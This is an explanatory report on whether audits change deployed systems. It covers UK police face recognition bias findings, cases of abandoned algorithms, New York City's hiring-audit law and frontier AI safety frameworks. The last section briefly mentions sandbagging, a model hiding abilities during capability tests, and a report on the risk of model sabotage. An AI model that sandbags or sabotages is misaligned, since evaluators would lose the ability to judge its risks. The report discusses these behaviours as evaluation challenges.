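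According to internal police documents cited by Wilding and Boffey, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold after police chiefs heard the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The share of searches that returned any possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" returned "results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

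In the documents, police acknowledged that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the effect of the bias. They wrote the documents before the public controversy, which makes them better evidence of motive than a press statement. The documents leave little doubt that police imposed the restriction because of the test and lifted it because they were losing leads.

### How many useful leads did police lose?

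The fall from 56% to 14% probably overstates the loss, because some of the "possible matches" were wrong. To judge the loss, police needed to know how many correct identifications they would miss.

Scottish figures suggest that few possible matches are useful to police. Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the database in 2023–24 and got 57 positive matches or leads, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review*. That is about 15 for every 1,000 searches. If other forces had similar results, 1,000 searches at the old threshold produced 560 lists of candidates and about 15 useful results. The higher threshold cut the number of lists to 140, but it is not known how many of the 15 useful results would have remained. Losing one might be justified to keep hundreds of innocent people off lists of possible suspects, but losing ten would have made the tool nearly worthless.

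The forces had a serious argument, because a human reviewer can reject a wrong candidate but can't recover a suspect the software left off the list. But Pete Fussey, who independently reviewed the London police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He also pointed out that false matches waste police time.

### What the laboratory measured

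The Home Office published the full results in December 2025, more than a year after the reversal. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets under 18. The testers placed one custody-style photograph of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody images, balanced by sex and between Asian, Black and white people. They ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's photograph in this database and 3,914 with it left out.

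With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The next table shows the results with a threshold. The second column gives the share of searches that returned the right person when that person was in the database. The other columns give the share that returned somebody else when the person was not in it.

| Threshold | Right person returned (%) | False match, everyone (%) | Black women | Black men | Asian people | White women | White men |
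|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 38.5 | 6.2 | 18.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 71.6 | 26.8 | 43.7 | 14.9 | 8.4 |

Press coverage highlighted the finding that Black women got almost 100 times as many false matches as white women at some settings. That ratio comes from the 0.80 row. It is imprecise because the white women's rate seems to be based on about one false match, but the gap is well beyond chance. The ratio is also a poor guide to which setting is worse. At 0.70 it falls to about five, but a search for a Black woman who isn't in the database returns a false match seven times in ten.

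Age mattered too. At 0.80 the false-match rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

A very high threshold creates a different inequality. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. At 0.85 false matches were rare in every group, and the software still found more than 95% of the volunteers in each. On these photographs, police could have removed most of the bias while missing few of the people in the database.

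But the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, and none came from security cameras, so a threshold of 0.85 would probably miss more correct matches in real investigations than in the test. The test database was also about a hundredth the size of the real one, so false matches would probably be more common in real searches. Police would have needed a similar test using their own camera footage and a database of realistic size to choose a threshold sensibly.

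### Who appears on the list by mistake

A false match in a database search harms someone who merely resembles the person in the camera footage, because their custody photograph may make them a suspect. The laboratory therefore also worked out which groups would make up the lists of wrong candidates if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of recent arrests.

At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the top wrong candidates but only about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation. White men made up 29% of the wrong candidates and 69% of the arrests. The figures in real police searches will differ, because the test database contained equal numbers from each group and the police database does not.

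The laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does. Software with equal error rates would still put more Black people on the lists if police searched for Black suspects more often. In South Wales, ethnic minority people made up 24% of the people officers chose for on-the-spot face checks in 2025, compared with about 7% of the population, according to figures relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

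### What the government disclosed

The Home Office's summary led with the finding that the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. It said the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The summary did not mention the raised threshold or its reversal, which became public only when Wilding and Boffey reported them about a week later.

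The department and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office said the 99% figure applied "at the operational setting used by police", and in the laboratory's results, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. At those settings, about 10% or more of searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned a false match. If the police setting is in that range, the circumstances were not very limited.

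CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a seller of face comparison software, reports, citing the police inspectorate, that British police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. Under the stricter threshold, the share had been 14%. The two figures may not count exactly the same searches, but the gap is too wide for the stricter threshold to have been in general use that year.

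The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had not known either. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police, and called this disappointing. She referred to "historical bias", although police were still using the algorithm.

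In spring 2025, a few months after the reversal and while the finding was still private, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to check every available image against the database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The inspectors may not have known about the test, in which case keeping the result private weakened a second watchdog's advice as well.

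### Do officers catch the false matches?

The government's main defence was that people make the decisions. A trained operator examines the candidates, and an investigating officer then reviews any match and looks for other evidence. The Home Office said these safeguards had always been in place, and police reissued the training and guidance after the test. As of November 2025, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a database search, according to the police documents.

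That record is only weak reassurance, because it relies on forces noticing and reporting their own mistakes, and it leaves out people whom police questioned but did not arrest. The laboratory did not test human reviewers, so its results can't show how much of the bias reviewers remove.

In February 2026 Liberty Investigates, a British investigative newsroom, and the Guardian reported that police had arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Retrospective facial recognition software had confused him with another person of South Asian heritage.

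The Home Office had also asked the inspectorate to check whether the safeguards worked. The inspectors reported on 11 November 2026. Their findings, as Bot Mutiny relayed them from the Guardian, weakened the defence. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did too little checking before acting on a possible match, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. Users had also searched with blurred pictures and pictures showing several faces.

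The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which exposed people who should no longer have been in the database to false matches.

### The replacement is not yet in use

The Home Office also responded by buying a better algorithm. It held an open competition, judged partly on the bidders' scores in its own test environment, and chose an algorithm from Idemia, the French company that did well in NIST's tests. The National Physical Laboratory then tested that algorithm and found settings that gave high accuracy with no significant demographic variation, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test.

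Test results therefore influenced which algorithm the government bought, though they may not be why it bought one. The department lists the purchase among its responses to the bias finding, but the algorithm is for a new national face matching service, which would have needed one anyway.

In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational tests of the new algorithm early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it should be in operation that year. But on 4 November 2026 the Home Office said in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that the algorithm would be available for forces to roll out "from next year". Police will therefore have used the biased software for more than two years after their chiefs learned of the problem.

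The November announcement described the new algorithm as "without bias", but the test summary said only that fair settings exist. The summary also said that policing could consider changing the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". Forces that find the fair setting too strict could therefore lobby against it, as they did in 2024. A better algorithm makes this less likely because it should lose fewer correct matches at a strict threshold.

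### Essex pauses its cameras

Essex Police used live face recognition from marked vans to compare passers-by with a watchlist, and commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to test the system. Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the researchers sent 188 actors past the cameras in Chelmsford while police were using the system. The system recognised about half of the people on the watchlist and very rarely made a false match. It recognised men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than other participants.

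The last finding concerns correct matches, whereas complaints about face recognition are usually about false ones. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, said an offender walking past the cameras was more likely to be caught if he was Black. Nobody on the watchlist is wrongly accused as a result, but police enforce the law more strictly against Black offenders.

There was much less evidence on false matches. The system misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the participants. The researchers considered this unlikely to be due to chance alone. If false matches fell on participants at random, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. At least three would be Black about 17% of the time, so the result would have been unremarkable with one fewer Black person among the six.

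The National Physical Laboratory had tested the same technology and found no statistically significant difference in correct matches. The two results are compatible, because in the laboratory the software also recognised Black men most often and white men least often, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. A street test may also reveal differences that a laboratory test does not show. When software recognises nearly everyone, as Cognitec's did without a threshold, the recognition rate for one group can't be much higher than for another. In Chelmsford, the software there missed half the watchlist, so larger differences were possible. The street results depended on the camera position, lighting and settings that Essex used, so they are a better guide to policing in Essex than to the product in general.

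Essex Police said it paused the cameras because of "potential bias", worked with the supplier to review the results and update the software, and then sought a further academic assessment. The ICO had been auditing the force, according to its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). It disclosed the pause in March 2026 and warned other forces to guard against the same risks.

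By then the pause was nearly over. The force told Wilding and Booth that it had revised its policies and was confident it could start using the cameras again. On 20 March the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2026) relayed a BBC report that the software had been updated and the force was set to resume. The force's statement gave no error rates for the updated system, so outsiders could not tell from it whether the update had removed the difference or the force had just decided to monitor it.

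### Why the weaker evidence led to the longer stop

The database test found large differences in false matches, while the Essex study found six errors and a difference in correct matches. Police did not respond more strongly to the database test, although its evidence of bias was stronger. Three other differences between the cases help to explain why.

One difference is control over the system. Essex Police ran its own vans and could switch them off without asking anyone. The database serves all 43 forces in England and Wales, the forces in Scotland and Northern Ireland, and several national agencies. A single decision by the chiefs' council changed the results for all of them, including forces that had not asked for the test or helped plan a response. The council represents the chiefs of the forces that complained, so the police who were losing leads had a direct way to get the decision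 reversed. People at risk of false matches had no such way, and most could not know that police had searched their photographs.

Acting on the finding also disrupted police work far more in the national case. Detectives across the country rely on the database to identify faces, and the higher threshold left 86% of searches with no result. Essex temporarily lost the use of some vans. Even the country's largest force, in London, made only about 60 arrests a month using live cameras, or more than 1,300 between January 2024 and September 2025. Essex could also expect a software update to solve the problem, whereas fixing the national database required waiting for a new algorithm.

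The last difference is who knew about the results. Few people outside the police and the Home Office knew of the database result, so the chiefs could reverse their decision without explaining it to a regulator or the public. Essex was under audit and had commissioned university researchers, whose report became public. Publicity did not start the pause, though. The ICO disclosed the pause about a week after the study came out, and by then the force had already worked with its supplier and sought a second assessment, which would normally take longer than a week. Essex probably expected others to see the result when it paused.

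Live cameras are also easier to scrutinise in general, because the public can see a marked van but not a database search. When the ICO audited five forces in 2026, it found that they complied better with data protection law in live use than in retrospective use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reported that the forces accepted all 107 of the ICO's recommendations at least in part.

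Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The police documents give the most direct evidence for the importance of lost leads, because forces themselves gave that as their reason.

### Expansion in 2026

Neither finding slowed the national spread of face recognition. In January 2026, a month after the database test became public, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced a fivefold increase in live face recognition vans, to 50. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live face recognition in March, according to POST, Parliament's research office. Retrospective searches rose from about 250,000 in 2024 to more than 290,000 in the year to March 2026.

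The government justified the expansion by pointing to arrests. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and the Home Office noted that crime there was 10.5% lower than a year before. The arrests are a real benefit, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence for the cameras because other changes in Croydon could have contributed to it.

Poor results did not stop the expansion either. In September 2026, Liang reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's railway police had spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no direct arrests.

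The findings may have had more influence on the planned rules. The Home Office released the database test alongside a public consultation on police face recognition, and in November 2026 it promised laws in response. Police technology will have to undergo independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules, and a code of practice will set standards for all forces.

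A duty to test would not have prevented the 2024 reversal, because an independent laboratory had already tested the software and found the bias. Police chiefs were free to keep the result private and undo their own remedy. The November announcement set no error rate at which a force must stop using a system, and it left unclear whether forces must report a failed test to the watchdog. The code of practice could still add both requirements.

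## How often do audits end a deployment, and under what conditions?

Nobody knows how often audits end a deployment. Researchers find their cases mainly through news reports and campaigns, which leave out audits that everyone ignored. In the cases they find, owners usually drop a system by choice, often after public criticism and often because they doubt it works. Courts can force an owner who refuses, but that tends to take years. New York City requires audits of some hiring software, but few employers have published an audit.

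### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 algorithms that critics wanted gone, including chatbots, hiring software and systems that allocate welfare benefits. By the time of the study, 24 had been abandoned, meaning someone with power over the system had stopped developing or using it because of actual or possible harm. The other 16 were still in use.

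The researchers searched academic papers, the web and three databases of AI incidents, and asked activists and other academics for more cases. They picked 40 that covered a range of uses and had enough public documentation for a timeline, stopping when further cases revealed no new kinds of events. This is a sensible way to study how campaigns unfold, but it means that 24 out of 40 can't be treated as a success rate.

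Studying only well-documented cases can overstate how often audits end a deployment. In an invented example, auditors find faults in 500 systems. Fifty of the findings get wide press coverage, and the owners drop 30 of those systems. The other 450 findings get little attention, and the owners drop 9. Anyone who studies only the publicized cases will conclude that 60% of findings end a deployment, but the true rate is 39 in 500, or about 8%. Studying only documented cases can also understate the rate, because an owner who quietly drops a system after a private warning leaves no public campaign to study.

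The 40 cases were campaigns, and some began when the public learned that a system existed, rather than with a test. Johnson and colleagues counted a product as abandoned if at least one customer dropped it. Dozens of US police departments used PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using it, the company changed its name to Geolitica and kept selling to other cities.

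The campaigns tended to go through six phases, though some skipped or repeated a phase:

1. Discovery: people learn that the system exists or that it does harm.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence, for example by auditing the system's output or requesting documents about its design.
3. Dissemination: they spread the evidence through the press, social media or protests.
4. Dialogue: the owner answers, sometimes by denying the problem.
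5. Decision: the owner repairs the system, drops it or leaves it alone, or an authority orders it to stop.
6. Death: the owner winds the system down, and the people it harmed may seek redress.

An audit usually belongs to the diagnosis phase, so critics still have to publicise it and get an answer before anything changes. The last phase often achieves little. When owners abandoned a system already in use, they usually did not revisit its past decisions. For example, the researchers knew of no employer that had reconsidered the applicants its software had rejected.

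To find out what speeds up abandonment, the researchers compared systems that fell within days with those that lasted months or years. They named seven factors:

- whether the people affected use the product themselves
- how the owner justifies the system
- how much else depends on it
- whether the owner told the public about it
- whether outsiders can test it
- how visible the criticism is
- whether lawmakers and regulators are willing to act

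These factors come from a close reading of timelines, and 40 cases are too few to separate the effects of seven factors that often occur together. A public chatbot, for instance, is easy to test, criticise with a screenshot and switch off.

### Why governments cancel systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study by Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Because it covers only these systems, it can't provide a rate either. It does record the reasons, and most systems had more than one.

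| Reason for pausing or cancelling | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
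| Other | 5 |
| Supplier withdrew the system | 3 |

Doubts about whether a system worked came up more than twice as often as the government's own concerns about privacy or bias. Auditors may therefore have a better chance of persuading a system's owner by showing that the system doesn't work than by showing that it is unfair. But the tally relies heavily on public documents, and an agency may find it less embarrassing to call a system ineffective than to admit that it discriminated.

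The total of 61 also overstates how many deployments ended. The researchers classed 18 entries as pre-emptive bans or moratoriums on face recognition or similar tools, although some of the police forces may already have tried the technology. Three systems never got past development, and nine ended after a pilot or test. Public bodies cancelled the remaining 31 after putting them into use. Media coverage contributed to 17 of those 31 cancellations, and a government review or legal challenge contributed to 18.

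Pilots deserve more attention than their small number suggests, because someone has to decide at the end of a pilot whether to continue. Once a system is in routine use, officials can ignore a bad result by doing nothing. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside experts to evaluate PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, during a trial. According to Redden and colleagues, the evaluation informed the state's decision not to go ahead.

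### How much does publicity help?

Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultants. They judged that journalists' audits had the most impact. Journalists' successes included a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using an audience-targeting tool for housing advertisements. Campaign groups also often got results, frequently by going to court. The effects of academic audits were often unclear.

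This comparison favours the journalists. The reviewers took the academic work from conference proceedings, which contain many papers that hardly anyone reads, but took the journalism from ProPublica and The Markup, two of the outlets best known for such investigations. A sample of all newspaper reporting on algorithms would probably look less impressive.

The academic audits that brought the most visible change publicly named a company or product and reached the press, activists or regulators, as Gender Shades did. Birhane and colleagues also concluded that an audit has more effect when it makes a specific demand of a specific target, which they thought mattered more than who carried out the audit or when.

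Oregon provides the clearest evidence on timing. The state's human services department had spent four years piloting software that predicted the risk of child abuse or neglect, to help staff screen calls. According to Johnson and colleagues, it decided to stop two weeks after the Associated Press published a story. Ron Wyden, one of the state's US senators, had asked the department about racial bias immediately after the story. After four years of work, the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the department may already have had doubts, and the senator's questions may have mattered more than the article.

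Sometimes the public does the testing. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping tended to show white faces and cut out Black ones. They tried it on more pictures and posted the results, as Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) describe in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*. Twitter had tested the tool for bias before using it and missed the problem. The company quickly promised to work on a fix and later stopped using an algorithm to crop photos.

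In Australia, an automated system for recovering welfare payments, known as robodebt, ran for nearly four years despite critical reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. It wrongly accused thousands of people of owing money.

The collections probably make publicity look more effective than it is, because researchers find cases through publicity. Johnson and colleagues report that owners were less likely to fix or drop a system if they dealt with critics privately. In one of their examples, the video-call company Zoom invited a critic of its virtual backgrounds to a call, and he came away believing the company was serious about fixing the problem. But a study based on public records will miss many private fixes, so it can't show how often private criticism works.

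### Can the owner manage without the system?

Developers or users chose to end most of the 24 abandoned systems. Stand-alone products were the easiest to drop. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after it began producing racist and misogynistic messages within a day of its release on Twitter.

A system that other work depends on is harder to remove. Arkansas used an algorithm to set disabled people's home care hours, and many had their hours cut. Removing it took three years and a court ruling, and officials then scrambled to set up a new process. Britain had a replacement ready in 2020, when students protested against exam grades that an algorithm had adjusted. The exam boards withdrew those grades and used the teachers' unadjusted assessments.

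These cases, and the contrast between Essex Police, who could stop using their camera vans, and the forces that all relied on one national database, suggest that deployers are more likely to abandon a system when they have an easy alternative. But the evidence is limited. Systems that are hard to replace are often government systems, whose subjects may not know that an algorithm is involved, so secrecy could explain part of the delay in abandoning them.

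Repair may be more likely when a product is hard to remove. Several hundred US hospitals used a model from Epic, a medical records company, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Johnson and colleagues recount that Epic rebuilt the model after independent investigations found flaws. The second version used different input data and predicted a different outcome. Epic also recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients' data.

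The outside tests probably influenced the redesign, because changing both the data a model uses and what it predicts goes well beyond a routine update. The advice about local data is also an admission that a model that is accurate in one hospital may be less accurate in another. But patients benefit only where a hospital installs the new version and follows the advice.

An organisation that drops a system cannot force other users to drop it. When Arkansas lost in court, the state had to pay three plaintiffs $460,000. The algorithm's developer, interRAI, paid nothing and could continue to supply it elsewhere.

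### What courts and regulators add

The most direct evidence is for deployments ended by legal action, because a court order names the system and gives reasons for stopping it. Legal action can also force an owner to stop using a system when they would otherwise refuse. In the Netherlands, a court stopped the government's fraud detection system, SyRI, in 2020, six years after it began. In Idaho, a lawsuit over cuts to home care for disabled people took 2,000 hours of lawyers' time and more than $40,000 in expert fees. The settlement guaranteed that people whose care had been cut would keep their original budgets.

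Johnson and colleagues found that every case decided by a court or regulator took much longer than the others, often several years. This is partly because only owners who refuse to give in early end up in court. The dates can also be misleading. The study counts Rite Aid's face recognition among the systems ended by an authority, but the company had already switched it off before the Federal Trade Commission banned it.

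Courts may act on grounds other than the fault an auditor measured. The Dutch court relied on the right to privacy, while the rulings in Arkansas and Idaho rested on due process and administrative law. An audit can support such a case, but a lawyer may win without one. "Legal action" is also a loose category in the Cardiff tally, since nine of its 19 cases were city council bans on face recognition or predictive policing.

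The threat of legal action can be enough to make a company drop part of a system. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set its scope. The company later said it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but Birhane and colleagues point out that this came only after a campaign group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. The complaint therefore deserves at least some of the credit for the change.

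### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City prohibits employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

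That autumn, 155 students searched for these documents as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students and researchers found audits from only 18 of 391 employers, and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. Most employers in the sample recruit Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

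A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, so one firm may need an audit while another using the same software does not. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

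With a full list of tested systems, researchers could track which ones their owners dropped. The collections of cases don't provide such a list. The law could have, but the city keeps no central register of audits, and outsiders can't tell which employers should have published an audit.

The published audits were also suspiciously favourable. They report an "impact ratio", which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. A common rule of thumb in US employment law treats anything below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios fell below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit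 and then declined to publish it.

Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad result. The fine for doing so is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit would give the plaintiffs evidence.

The law did stop some use of the tools, but not through test results. One employer told the researchers that it complied by not using such software for jobs in New York, though it used it elsewhere. Other employers also avoided the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. The duty to test and publish was enough to deter these employers, so they could have dropped fair tools as well as biased ones.

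A later state audit suggests that the city missed many violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city had found minimal non-compliance. DCI sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but the figures are the comptroller's.

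Enforcement may now become stricter. DCWP has a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement could lead more employers to publish their audits. But the law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, so an employer that publishes a poor result can keep using the tool unless someone brings a case under separate discrimination law.

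## How are dangerous-capability evaluations meant to trigger action?

New York City's hiring law sets no level of bias at which an employer must stop using a tool. Frontier safety frameworks, by contrast, are meant to have a company decide how it will respond before it tests a model for dangerous abilities. In practice, companies write the thresholds, run most of the tests and judge the results themselves, and the tests are often inconclusive about whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had made one of the clearest promises in these policies, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

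The research group METR proposed such policies in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by December 2025 20 companies had promised to evaluate their models for severe risks and manage any they found, and 12 had published a policy.

### From a described harm to a decision

The policies differ, but the process usually has six steps. Biological weapons are the most common example.

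1. Describe the harm. Company staff work out how somebody could use a model to cause it, for example by getting help to grow and release a virus. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves these descriptions.
2. Set a capability threshold. The company chooses the level of ability at which it must act. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
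3. Test the model. The company's evaluators, sometimes with outside experts, try to bring out its full ability.
4. Allow a safety margin. The company plans to act before a model reaches the threshold, because tests miss things and the next model may be much stronger.
5. Decide whether the model has reached the threshold. Senior managers do this on the evaluators' advice.
6. Act. The company adds safeguards or holds the model back until it has them.

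The 2021 baseline in OpenAI's threshold matters because if OpenAI instead compared its model with rivals' current products, a dangerous model would count as harmless once another dangerous one was on the market. Google DeepMind similarly measures added harm against a world without generative AI.

An evaluator who stops when a model refuses to answer hasn't measured its full ability, since a determined attacker would rephrase the question or try again. If a model solves a hard problem on 20% of attempts, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one correct answer, though the attacker still has to recognise which answer is correct. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step. It thought the risk of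 having badly underestimated its models was low. METR found commitments to bring out models' full ability in only seven of the 12 policies.

### When a test can't rule the danger out

A test can show that a model has an ability, show that it lacks it, or be inconclusive. Easy tests are mainly useful for showing that an ability is missing. If a model can't answer basic questions about viruses despite the evaluators' best efforts, it almost certainly can't guide a novice through making a weapon. If it answers them all, it may be dangerous, or it may know only textbook material and be little help when an experiment goes wrong.

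Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. It added that passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either, and called this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

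A company's response to an ambiguous test result depends on where its policy puts the burden of proof. Such a result triggers action if the policy requires added safeguards unless tests show that a model is safely below the threshold, but not if it requires them only once tests show that the model is dangerous. From October 2024 Anthropic's policy required it to show that a model was far enough from each threshold, and Anthropic says it added safeguards in the ambiguous cases. That is a sensible response to uncertainty, but Anthropic had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would convince rivals and governments to act. It conceded that its uncertainty about whether models had passed the thresholds made its case to them weak.

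The same difficulty arises in evaluating whether models could speed up AI research that leads to more capable models. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for this ability, but said that ruling the threshold out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Although it had decided that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

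Even a clear failure on a test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because the model might hide it during testing, which researchers call sandbagging. The face recognition algorithms NIST tested could not distort their results in a comparable way.

### Why a sixfold buffer and a fourfold interval?

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a numerical safety margin. It measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in efficiency. A model trained with three times the computing power and methods three times as efficient has nine times the effective compute. Anthropic had to test at every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch later improvements, such as those from further training. A model was supposed to pass only if one with six times its effective compute would still be below the danger threshold.

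The buffer had to be larger than the interval between tests. For example, if a model passes at an effective compute of 100, the next test is due at 400.

| Buffer at the first test | Lowest level at which danger could begin | Next test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 300 | 400 | Models between 300 and 400 could be dangerous with no test due |
| Fourfold | 400 | 400 | The test could come just as the danger begins |
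| Sixfold | 600 | 400 | The company gets a warning while its models are still safe |

With the sixfold buffer, a model at 400 units of effective compute would fail the test if the danger began at 600, because 600 is only 1.5 times 400. The company would then have to prepare safeguards before its effective compute grew by another 50%. That would take about ten weeks if effective compute grew ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic uses as an illustration in its current policy. The buffer also had to cover errors in the tests, so the actual warning time could have been shorter.

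The arithmetic was sound, but nobody could measure the sixfold buffer reliably, because that means predicting the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on rough estimates instead. It had also completed a round of tests three days late.

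Anthropic's next policy dropped the fixed buffer. It kept the fourfold interval in effective compute but extended the three-month interval to six months, and it asked for informal estimates of how further progress would affect a model's abilities. The 2026 policy instead requires risk reports every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model. At ninefold annual growth, effective compute triples in six months, so this schedule isn't necessarily slower than the old one. But the policy no longer states a safety margin that outsiders could check.

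### How three companies' frameworks compare

The table compares the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which was still listed as the latest on 2 December, with the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks in force at the end of 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using weapons that could cause catastrophe | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Help to groups with low or medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
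| Action required | Keep safeguards at least as strong as those in place since 2025 | No release until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk | Release only after an internal body accepts the case for safety |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| If a rival releases a comparable model without safeguards | No promise to hold back | May lower its own safeguards, on conditions | Treats some measures as recommendations to the whole industry |

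The three companies' biology thresholds describe much the same danger. All three also have thresholds for cutting-edge AI research, and OpenAI has a "Critical" level at which safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. This matters because thieves could steal a model, or staff could misuse it, before it is released.

Exceptions are mostly up to the people who make the ordinary decisions. If a chief executive can decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, the company hardly needs a formal exception. Anthropic adds a check if it justifies going ahead largely on the ground that rivals' models already create similar risks. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must then both approve, and the company must publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

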